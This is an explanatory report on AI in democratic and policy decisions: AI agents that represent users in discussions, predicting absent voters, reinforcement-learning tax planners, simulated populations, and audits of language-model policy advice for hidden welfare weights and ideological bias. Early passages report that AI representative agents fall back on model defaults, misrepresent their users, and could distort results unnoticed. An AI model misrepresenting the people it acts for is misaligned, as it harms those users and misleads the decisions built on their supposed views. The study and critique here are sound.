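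3. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the possible group statements, and can add a statement of its own.
4. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner and updates it whenever a ranking changes.
5. A weekly email shows the user one thing the agent has done, chosen because it seems most likely to misrepresent them. The user can edit, rewrite or withdraw it.

At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents from outside the site produced opinions that were just as similar, even though they probably ran on a wider range of models. Longer notes did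 not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's default answers. If so, their errors are correlated, and 54 agents may add far fewer than 54 independent opinions.

Users are supposed to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting the notes changes what the agent writes in future, but the user has to find and edit each earlier opinion separately. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort results while making participation look broad, and that the people affected might never notice.

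### Whether to count the absent

The best argument for AI representatives is that leaving people out also produces errors. In the example with 1,000 citizens, counting only the 400 who voted picks the wrong winner, and a decent predictor corrects the error. People who lack time or digital skills have not agreed to let everyone else decide for them. A group that makes a hundred small decisions a week cannot vote on each one, so the realistic alternative to virtual democracy is usually to let an official decide.

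Consent is easiest to establish when people build their own model. Participants in the food project spent hours on theirs and chose the version that would represent them, and Habermolt's users signed up. A city that predicted absent residents' votes from existing records would not have their permission. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 25 per cent of respondents in one survey favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. That is weak evidence that they would let a model vote in their name, and it does not establish consent from the other 75 per cent. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) suggests that AI representatives may arrive because technology makes them inevitable, without broad agreement that anyone should pursue them.

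The city could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the predictions as a forecast beside the actual vote count. A forecast that absent residents favour B by 55 to 45 per cent would give the council a reason to extend the vote or knock on doors, and no resident would have a vote cast for them without their knowledge.

Forecasting votes still puts residents' privacy at risk. To predict votes well, the city needs to know what each resident cares about, and a file of everyone's predicted votes would be valuable to a political campaign or a vindictive official. Such predictions also weaken the secret ballot, since anyone who can run a person's model can see how it predicts they would vote. Majumdar and colleagues leave open how to protect voters' privacy when training such models, and who should choose the data. If the city needs only the total, it can predict votes for groups of residents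 and delete the individual records.

People also change their minds, sometimes because of the process itself. One volunteer in the food project had been inconsistent about whether larger organisations should get more food, and decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. If someone never returns, their model keeps voting according to their old views. Habermolt can't distinguish a user who edits an opinion to correct the agent from one who has changed their mind. Sensible precautions would be to have each model expire after a fixed period and abstain on questions unlike any its owner has answered.

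Finally, some people abstain on purpose. They may consider the vote unfair, or may think only those affected should decide. Majumdar and colleagues exclude deliberate abstainers from their proposal because these people may not want AI representation, but a city would have to ask people why they abstained to know whom to exclude. Mistakes could be serious, for example when a referendum is valid only if half the citizens vote. A boycott that holds turnout to 40 per cent would defeat the referendum, but adding predicted votes for the other 60 per cent would make it valid, against the boycotters' wishes.

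## Searching for better policies in simulated economies

A government cannot work out what a policy would do from a forecast of how absent residents would vote, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. Suppose it wants to tax a group that would earn £100 million in total if untaxed. A 50 per cent rate will not necessarily raise more than a 30 per cent rate, because some people will work less or retire early. Economists measure this response with a number called elasticity. In the simplest model, the group's income in millions of pounds is 100 × (1 − rate)^elasticity. At a 50 per cent rate, the group would earn £50 million if the elasticity were 1, but only £12.5 million if it were 3.

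| Elasticity | Revenue at 30% | Revenue at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30m | £50m |
| 1 | £21m | £25m |
| 3 | £10.3m | £6.3m |

The best tax rate depends on how people respond to it, and a government can't test many tax schedules on its citizens to find out. An AI planner can test thousands on simulated people, but its results are only as good as the model of how those people behave, and researchers have built these models in very different ways.

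### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates 4 or 10 workers in a small world called Gather-Trade-Build. The workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Each house requires one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort. A simulation runs for 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

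A neural network controls the workers and learns by reinforcement to raise each worker's utility:

Utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the total effort so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η is 0.5, for example, 21 more coins are worth 2 units of effort to a worker who has 100 coins, but only about 1 unit to a worker who has 400. The workers specialise without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gather and sell materials, and the most skilled buy materials and build.

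The planner is a second neural network. At the start of each tax year it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner receives data on incomes, possessions and market prices but not on skill, just as a real tax office can't observe how much someone could earn.

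The planner's reward is the rise in social welfare from one step to the next. Zheng and colleagues tried two measures of welfare. One was equality times productivity, a score that doesn't change when the richest person gains an extra pound. They call the other utilitarian, but it weights each worker's utility in inverse proportion to income, so it favours the poor more than an unweighted sum would.

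### Why learning on two levels is unstable

The workers learn to do well under the taxes, and the planner learns which taxes lead to high welfare given what the workers do. This two-level learning is harder than learning a game like Go, where the rules stay the same, because every change in the taxes changes which actions benefit the workers most.

If welfare falls after the planner raises the top tax rate, the rate may be bad, or the workers may not have adjusted to it yet. If the planner reacts immediately, it learns from a temporary effect, and the workers have to start adjusting again. A more serious failure can happen early in training, when the planner and the workers both act almost at random. Workers who spend effort and then lose their earnings to a random high tax learn to do nothing. After that, changing the tax rate has no effect, so the planner can't learn either.

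Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in stages. The workers first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for effort rose gradually, and then for a billion steps with taxes. At the start of this second stage, the researchers capped the tax rates and made the planner set them almost at random, so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules. The planner began to optimise only after this. When the researchers let it start too early, it failed to improve. Even with staged training, welfare swung up and down for much of the early training.

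### What the planner found

The researchers first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. In a one-step economy, 100 workers each choose their hours once, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. The economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy in 2001:

Rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that the welfare function gives to people above a certain income, a rises with the ratio of people earning about that income to people earning more, and e is the elasticity. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, the rate is 31 per cent when the elasticity is 0.87 and 12 per cent when it is 3. The AI planner arrived at nearly the same rates and the same welfare without using the formula.

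No formula gives the best taxes for Gather-Trade-Build. With four workers, the planner's taxes beat the Saez formula by more than 8 per cent on the utilitarian measure and more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The comparison was fair because the researchers ran the formula with many elasticities and kept the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the four-worker gains but qualifies them with the word "reportedly".

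The formula did worse because it assumes that people respond to taxes independently. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied only to the most skilled builder, but it also lowered the incomes of the two least skilled workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them and prices fell. The usual statistical method estimated the elasticity at 0.87, while the formula worked best with a value of about 3. As the example above shows, that difference can lower a tax rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

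The planner's taxes in the four-worker world were unlike any familiar system, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on either side. High earners learned to exploit this by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent between 39 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128.8 in tax, while one who earns 20 coins in the first year and 300 in the second pays only 80.4 on the same total. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It did not occur under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates only rise with income, so uneven earnings save no tax. The planner's taxes still raised the most revenue, but the simulated workers could not hide income or use accountants.

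There are stronger reasons to doubt that such a schedule would work in a real country. One is that the utilitarian gain shrank from 8 to 2 per cent when the number of workers rose from four to ten. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the gain could shrink further in a country with millions of workers. Another is that the schedule depended heavily on the details of the simulated world. Repeated training in the same world produced similar taxes, but changing which workers started near the wood could change the rate on high incomes. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts well. That is true if the model matches the economy, but a government with a slightly wrong model would get taxes designed for a different economy. It would also struggle to notice the mistake, because the researchers say that nobody can explain the schedules intuitively. They state that their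 conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world".

### Democratic AI

Someone has to choose a welfare measure for the AI Economist. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes instead, rewarding a planner for finding a rule that people would vote for after trying it.

The rule divides the proceeds of an investment game. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One always gets 10, and the other three get equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a referee divides it. The planner competed with three traditional rules. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins, while the other three have 4 each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

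| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 back, so contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but leaves the initial inequality in place. The liberal egalitarian rule encourages poorer players to contribute, but the richer player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9. In an experiment with 756 people, richer players' contributions stayed flat under this rule.

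Training a planner on live games would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players:

1. They collected games from about 4,000 participants.
2. They trained neural networks to predict how much a player would contribute next, given the game so far.
3. They added a voting model, in which a virtual player probably votes for the rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins.
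4. They trained the planner to win these votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the traditional rules and mixtures of them.
5. They tested the resulting rule on people, added the new games to the data and repeated the process.

The planner's final rule also pays people according to the share of their own coins they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore helps those who start with less and penalises free riders. The planner has no memory of earlier rounds, which makes its rule simple enough to describe in words, unlike the AI Economist's taxes.

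In the tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in some final rounds played for money. The chance of each rule being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by misreporting a preference.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
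| Planner trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

(An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives 63.3 per cent against the human referees.)

The AI's rule did much better against the liberal egalitarian rule when players started with equal amounts. When everyone started with 10 coins, it won 64.5 per cent of the votes. In the two most unequal conditions combined it won 47.4 per cent, which Koster and colleagues describe as no reliable difference between the two rules. The earlier version of the paper reports these two conditions separately. Where the poorer players had only 2 coins each, the AI's rule got 162 of 372 votes, or 43.5 per cent, while the virtual players had predicted 51.3 per cent. This was the only one of the 15 comparisons with traditional rules in which people preferred the alternative,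 and the only one in which the virtual players predicted the wrong winner.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the AI to give a richer player a low payout, and they under-rewarded poorer players who contributed most of what they had. But they had practised on only a few games, while the AI's training involved 10,000 rounds of updates, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an experienced mediator or tax official could do.

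The planner trained on rational players, who adjusted their contributions only to increase their own earnings, matters more for policy. The two planners did about equally well when all the players started with the same amount. Under unequal conditions, the planner trained on rational players learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. When real people tried its rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. The AI Economist may have the same problem, because its workers also pursue only their own utility.

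### What a majority leaves out

In every unequal version of the game, three of the four players were poorer than the fourth. A planner trained to win votes will therefore tend to favour the poor. If three players were rich and one was poor, the same reward could produce a rule that favours the rich. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a tyranny of the majority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as constitutions protect minorities. That would be sensible, but somebody would have to decide which protections to add and how much weight to give them, which is the choice that voting was supposed to replace.

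Votes also don't measure how much people gain or lose. A rule that gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth would win by three votes to one. The players seem to have voted mostly for their own benefit. In a questionnaire, the best predictor of someone's vote was which referee they thought would make them better off, so the votes are weaker evidence of which rule players thought was fair.

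Dividing money can also produce the voting cycles that Condorcet described. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are dividing 90 coins. A split of 45, 45 and 0 loses to one of 0, 50 and 40, because Bob and Cat both gain. That split loses to 40, 0 and 50, which in turn loses to the first one. Koster and colleagues found no cycles among the traditional rules. Those rules treat all players alike, so none can target a particular player. A real policy can single people out by age, region or occupation, which gives a planner designed to win votes many more ways to build a majority at someone's expense.

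Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government". In their account, people choose the rival policies, interpret what the planner finds and decide whether to use it.

### Language models as workers and planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the workers and the planner with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 workers gets a written character, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who thinks higher taxes punish success. The researchers drew the workers' skills from a curve fitted to 2023 US census data. Each worker reads a summary of its recent income and taxes, then chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of incomes and welfare, along with the best taxes so far, and can move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points. The model itself does not change during the simulation, so it "learns" only from the text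 it receives.

Two-level learning remains a problem. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare when tax years lasted 8 steps and 90 per cent when they lasted 128, because workers then had time to adjust before the taxes changed again. Tax years longer than 128 steps made no further difference.

A Saez-style search produced better taxes than the language model, although the paper's abstract claims that the model improved on Saez's approach. In the main test, the search raised welfare by 114 per cent over the US federal schedule, compared with 93 per cent for the language model. The Saez method also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. Karten and colleagues point out that it started from the language model's solution and would not have found the best taxes without it. This suggests that a language model could help by finding a starting point for a conventional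 method to improve.

The 93 per cent welfare gain is suspiciously large, and much of it may come from removing a penalty that the simulation itself introduced. Workers lost utility when the language model judged that they would be dissatisfied with their taxes, and the researchers set the penalty so that being one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. *TaxAgent* (2025), which also uses a language model to set taxes, makes the more modest claim that equality improved without a substantial loss of productivity.

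Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, while the third had about 25 per cent less utility. This reproduces the majority problem without human voters. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who was in charge.

### The Lucas critique

Policy makers use past data to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why this can fail. People's past behaviour was partly a response to past policy, so a pattern in the data may disappear when the policy changes. Suppose households spent a third of a one-off £300 rebate. A minister who wants to pay £300 every year can't assume that they will again spend a third, because people who expect the money every year may save less of each payment.

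Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist avoids the Lucas critique because its workers adapt to each new policy. This is only partly right, because the workers change their behaviour but the researchers set their goals, their possible actions and how much they dislike effort in advance. They tuned some of these settings so that incomes would roughly match those in the United States in 2018. If a reform changed how people feel about work, or gave them a new option such as moving abroad, the simulation would not capture the effect. The workers also practise for a billion steps, whereas a real taxpayer may take years to notice a loophole, or never find it.

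The virtual players in Democratic AI are more exposed to the critique because they copy past human behaviour. A planner searching for new rules will tend to find some that no human in the data ever faced, and the virtual players' responses to those rules are guesses. The researchers tried each new rule on real people and added the results to the data, which is a better safeguard than any feature of the model. A city can test a parking charge this way, but testing a pension reform is much harder.

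Language models are trained on text about a vast range of policies, so they may be useful for assessing a new one. But that text also includes economists' predictions, and a simulated worker could act as a textbook predicts instead of as a real worker would. Karten and colleagues argue that elections mitigate the critique because they let the rules evolve with the economy. Elections can change who sets the taxes, but that doesn't show that simulated workers respond to taxes as people do.

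Many economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead. Central banks use these models widely. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) had a language model choose policies inside six DSGE models and scored it on the simulated results. They argue that a policy can sound reasonable but be inconsistent with how an economy changes over time, partly because its effects may take several quarters to appear. Their method can expose such policies, but the scores are only as reliable as the economic models that produce them.

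### Testing simulated people against real ones

The best evidence on language models comes from *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026), which gave 13 models the histories of real American households from six surveys and asked them to predict what each household did next. Some tasks involved a policy or a shock, including the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments and job loss. *HouseholdBench* compared the models with a forecast that the household would not respond.

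On numerical questions of this kind, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had errors 13.6 per cent lower than a forecast of no response, a modest improvement. Over all the numerical tasks, an older technique, gradient-boosted trees, did better, with errors 19 per cent below those of a no-change forecast. But the trees need training data on the same outcome, and a government may have none for a new policy. A small language model trained on other household tasks also improved on the policy tasks, which were not in its training data. This is an encouraging sign that some of what models learn about households carries over to new policies.

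The models were equally accurate on data released after their training ended, so they probably weren't just recalling answers. This check can't cover the 2001 and 2008 rebates, which economists have written about extensively, so the models may have recalled those results. The models also consistently overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. None of them beat the no-change forecast on questions about people's beliefs, such as how likely they thought they were to lose their job, because the models predicted larger changes in beliefs than actually occurred.

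Predicting what households do is also easier than predicting what a policy changes. Suppose the average household spends £2,000 a month without a rebate and £2,060 with one. A simulation that predicts £2,000 and £2,100 is within 2 per cent both times, but it overstates the effect of the rebate by two thirds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that language models whose answers looked as realistic as those of conventional trained models made errors about twice as large on the effects of an intervention. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) repeated a survey experiment with language models and found that several effects went in the right direction, but their size varied from model to model. A finance ministry needs to know the size, because a rebate might be worth its cost if it raises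 spending by £100 but not if it raises it by £60.

Adding more simulated people does not solve this. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas. One of its experiments simulates China's 2018 income tax reform, which raised the monthly deduction from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan, starting from households' finances before the change. Using a real reform is the right approach because researchers can then check the simulation against data. But if the same model produces every persona's decisions, the errors in those decisions are probably correlated, however many personas there are.

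A simulation can get the average response right but the range of responses wrong. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) based its personas on survey research among Dutch social-housing tenants and found that moderate responses to a renovation were easier to predict than extreme ones, though a landlord who needs tenants' consent would most want to know about the extreme ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related failure. For example, a model might correctly state that 40 per cent of tenants oppose a renovation, yet produce far fewer opponents when it plays the tenants one at a time. The paper advises against using simulated populations in place of real survey data for policy.

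### Checks before using a simulated result

If a simulation recommends a new property tax to a city, officials should first test it on an earlier tax change that its designers did not use to build it. They should compare the predicted changes in payments, house sales and arrears with the actual changes, not only the levels before and after. If the simulation uses a language model, a recent or little-known reform is a better test than a famous one. Officials should also test simpler methods on the same reform, such as assuming that nobody responds to the tax or using a standard formula with a well-chosen elasticity. If the simulation doesn't predict the reform's effects more accurately than these methods, the city has no reason to prefer its recommendation.

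The next check is to change the assumptions. In the table at the start of this section, a 50 per cent tax does better than a 30 per cent tax if the elasticity is 1 but worse if it is 3. A city that doesn't know which is closer to the truth should look for a policy that does reasonably well with both. It should also vary the number of simulated residents, the language model and the wording of the instructions. Some differences between runs are due to chance, so each policy needs many runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines whether starting the runs being compared from the same random numbers reduces this noise. Its case study compares simulated economies with and without a universal basic income.

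The officials should then see the results for each group of residents, including the worst-off households within each group. A 5 per cent rise in total welfare could hide a large loss for pensioners who own a house but have little income. The officials should also ask tax advisers how a client could pay less under the new rules. An hour with a good adviser may reveal more than another million simulated steps, because the adviser can suggest moves that the designers didn't make available to the simulated workers.

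Finally, the city should try the policy on a small scale if the law allows it, with a comparison group and a date for deciding whether to continue. Before the trial, it should publish the simulation's forecast and the size of error that would make it abandon the policy. If the simulation predicts a 1 per cent rise in arrears and they rise by 6 per cent, the city should stop, even if total revenue is close to the forecast.

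## Asking a language model for policy advice

Building and checking a simulation takes months, so an official with a decision due on Friday is more likely to ask a general-purpose language model what to do. Suppose a council's care home for 30 people loses £400,000 a year, and an official asks a model whether to close it. The model will answer within seconds and give reasons, even if the official hasn't supplied the forecasts the answer depends on or said how much weight to give each outcome.

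### A procedure for asking

RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) describes a more careful way to ask. It borrows from operations research, where programs often search for a good plan by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. With two additions, the procedure looks like this for the care home:

1. State the objectives and constraints: what the council wants, what it can spend, whose needs it must meet and which risks it must avoid.
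2. Ask for several options, including leaving things as they are, without a recommendation.
3. Have the model play the people affected, such as a resident's daughter, a care worker and a taxpayer. Each one criticises the options and suggests changes.
4. Have the model adopt the suggestions that best serve the objectives overall and write a new version.
5. Repeat the criticism and revision until the changes become minor.
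6. Check the evidence: a person opens each source and confirms that it supports the claim.

(The additions are the request for several options and the final check.)

RAND tried its procedure on one case, a strategy for reducing violent crime, and reports that the resulting draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the one it got by simply asking for a strategy. It calls the work a "very small-scale pilot" and says that such drafts are only good for starting a discussion. Comparing two drafts can't show whether either strategy would reduce crime, and several rounds of criticism will tend to add detail whether or not the detail is good.

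The revision step also involves a hidden value judgment, because the model has to weigh the daughter's objections against the taxpayer's to decide which suggestions help "overall". The official can make this judgment instead by asking the model to list the suggestions and who gains and loses from each, then choosing among them.

Simulated stakeholders are useful for catching obvious objections, but like other simulated populations, they vary too little. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that six models' predictions of survey respondents' life satisfaction varied much less than the real answers. A simulated daughter will probably object to the longer journey to visit her mother. If the real daughter objects because no other home has staff who speak her mother's language, the council will have to learn that from her.

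A second model can't yet replace the person who checks the sources. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) had AI systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The systems were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time, far better than guessing, but an official relying on them would still get a wrong verdict about half the time. The researchers tested basic configurations and expect newer models might do better.

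Models do better when people have already gathered the evidence. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) extracted findings by hand from 110 British and American reports on care homes, fostering and child protection, then asked three models to turn them into recommendations. Experts rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations at about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence and judged about 60 per cent of them actionable. It is hard to say whether 60 per cent is good without a matching figure for recommendations written by people. Instructions written by subject experts produced better results than generic ones, an improvement any office could easily copy.

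### How four models divided a welfare budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets. Each budget had 12 areas split into 72 categories. The table compares the models' average allocation with the approximate shares that European governments spend, and with the share each area would get from an equal split across the 72 categories.

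| Area | Models' average | Actual share | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 40–45% | 6.9% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% | 15.3% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% | 9.7% |
| Family | 5.9% | 8–10% | 8.3% |

(The figures for pensions and housing are for Spain. In Germany the models gave them 14.1 and 8.2 per cent.)

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, which often concerns housing and youth unemployment, more than actual budgets. That may be true, but the experiment also steered the models towards these topics. The instructions for Spain mentioned the housing crisis and youth unemployment of 28 per cent. The form had seven categories for housing and only five for pensions, and the models gave housing slightly less than it would have received if the money had been divided equally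 among all categories. The form also included education, justice and the environment, although the actual shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94 per cent, so any model that funded schools had to give another area less than its actual share.

Actual budgets are also a doubtful standard. They show what governments have promised in the past, and a model's lower pension spending may reflect different priorities. But a minister who followed the advice literally would have to cut Spanish pensions by well over half, and the models' budgets don't show how anyone could do that.

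The differences between models are more informative, because all four received the same form and instructions. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent, a difference of $69 billion. All six of Claude's answers were between about 24 and 26 per cent, so the difference did not come from one unusual run. DeepSeek's answers for Spanish health care, by contrast, ranged from 7 to 24 per cent, so two officials who each asked it once could have received answers $66 billion apart.

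The paper's significance tests add little to this. With six answers from each of four models, the test statistic can't exceed 23, but the paper reports values up to 49.5. The tests probably counted each category within a budget as an independent answer.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany, even though the instructions described different problems. Claude adapted its budget most, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. All four models are now dated, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were already old when the researchers ran the audit in April 2026. An office that uses a newer model would need to repeat the audit.

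### The welfare function inside a recommendation

Any recommendation that helps some people and harms others implies a welfare function. A model's advice to close the care home implies that the £400,000 is worth more than what the residents lose.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines which social welfare function language models use when none is specified. The researchers had 20 models distribute tasks, mostly factual questions and mathematics problems, among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Giving the work to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the cost but distributed the work less equally. The researchers multiplied equality by efficiency to get a score much like the one in the AI Economist.

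Most of the models favoured efficiency. They scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality, where 1 means that everyone gets the same amount of work, compared with 0.82 for assigning tasks at random. The best model's combined score was 30.1, while a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. Random assignment scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models. The models' approach also changed easily. They distributed tasks less equally when the researchers limited the length of the models' answers, and more equally when the instructions included threats or temptations.

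Sharing out mathematics problems among language models is very different from dividing rent support among families, and each model saw only the last three rounds, which may have made equal sharing harder. But *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar tendency in a different kind of test. Models mostly chose efficient divisions, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the result was very unequal, and they did so more often than human respondents.

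An official can measure the weights in a model's advice by varying who gains and how much. Suppose a rent subsidy would give 100 poor households £1,000 a year each. For the same cost, a fare discount would benefit 100 middle-income households. The official asks the model to choose, raises the value of the discount step by step, and then repeats the questions with a different description of the poor households. The answers might look like this:

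| Gain per middle-income household | Advice if the poor households are pensioners | Advice if they are young families |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | Rent subsidy | Rent subsidy |
| £1,500 | Rent subsidy | Rent subsidy |
| £2,000 | Fare discount | Rent subsidy |
| £2,500 | Fare discount | Rent subsidy |
| £3,000 | Fare discount | Fare discount |

In this invented example, a pound for a poor pensioner counts 1.5 to 2 times as much as a pound for a middle-income household, while a pound for a poor young family counts 2.5 to 3 times as much. A council might defend either weight, but it hasn't chosen either of them, and it would probably be surprised by the difference.

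The advice can also change because the model has misread the facts. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes misreading from a change in priorities. A community group has promised to run a workshop for four people, but could run a different one for seven. The tester asks which workshop the group should choose, and separately asks which one keeps the promise and which serves more people. The tester then swaps the labels A and B and asks again. If the answers about the facts stay correct while the recommendation changes, the cause is how the model weighs promises against numbers. In another version, the promised workshop also serves more people, so if the model still recommends the other one, the problem is something other than how it weighs the two.

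Asking a model for its weights is quicker than testing it but less reliable, because the weights it gives may differ from those it applies. The best solution is for the council to choose the weights, put them in the instructions, and use the same kind of test to check that the model follows them.

### Errors about what policies do

A model can also slant its advice through its forecasts. For example, someone who trusts markets expects a minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours government intervention expects employment to hold up. If a model leans towards one of these views, its answer will still look like a summary of the research.

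*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Qwen families on findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each question described a setting and asked whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no clear effect or had mixed effects. In 1,056 cases, the interventionist and market viewpoints predicted different answers, and in 878 of those the published result matched one of them. On average, the models were right 70.3 per cent of the time when the result matched the interventionist prediction and 59.8 per cent when it matched the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist side, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the market side.

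The gap was 20 percentage points in health care and 15 in welfare, but only 1 in trade. When the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty, the overall gap barely shrank, to 9.5 points. Showing the model a solved example did not reliably remove the gap either.

Ideology may not be the cause, however. The published results favoured the interventionist side 57.7 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knew only this, and guessed that side 57.7 per cent of the time, would correctly predict 57.7 per cent of the interventionist results and 42.3 per cent of the market ones, a gap of 15 points without any political leaning. The models' own answers favoured the interventionist side at nearly the same rate, 59.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that journals may also publish some kinds of result more readily than others. The study also relied on language models to determine what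 each viewpoint would predict, although two economics professors approved most of a sample.

Whatever the cause, a health department should treat a model's forecast that an intervention will work with more caution than the model's average accuracy would warrant. It should also ask for the size of the effect and the studies behind it, because the test covered only the direction of effects.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) looked for errors in a less familiar setting, Romanian law. They gave 15 legislative proposals to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Llama models, and asked for the most likely official justification. Each model answered five times per proposal, for 450 answers in all. Another language model scored the answers against the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5. The GPT and Claude models scored about 4.6,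 and the Llama models between 3.75 and 4.

The models did best on proposals that put European Union directives into national law, which tend to follow a template. They did worst on proposals with a local political history, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, and invented plausible general reasons for them. Claude Haiku often identified the right kinds of argument but gave wrong dates and article numbers, which a busy legislator would probably miss.

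These scores are probably too generous, because the judge never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer answers higher marks. The study also tested justifications rather than advice. A memorandum gives the reasons that a law's sponsors chose to publish, so a model that can reproduce them can write a convincing case for a law someone has already drafted. It might write an equally convincing case for the opposite law. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local circumstances is a greater danger than a fixed political leaning, but the study can't settle that because it covered only 15 proposals and didn't test political leaning directly.

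### Advice that depends on who asks

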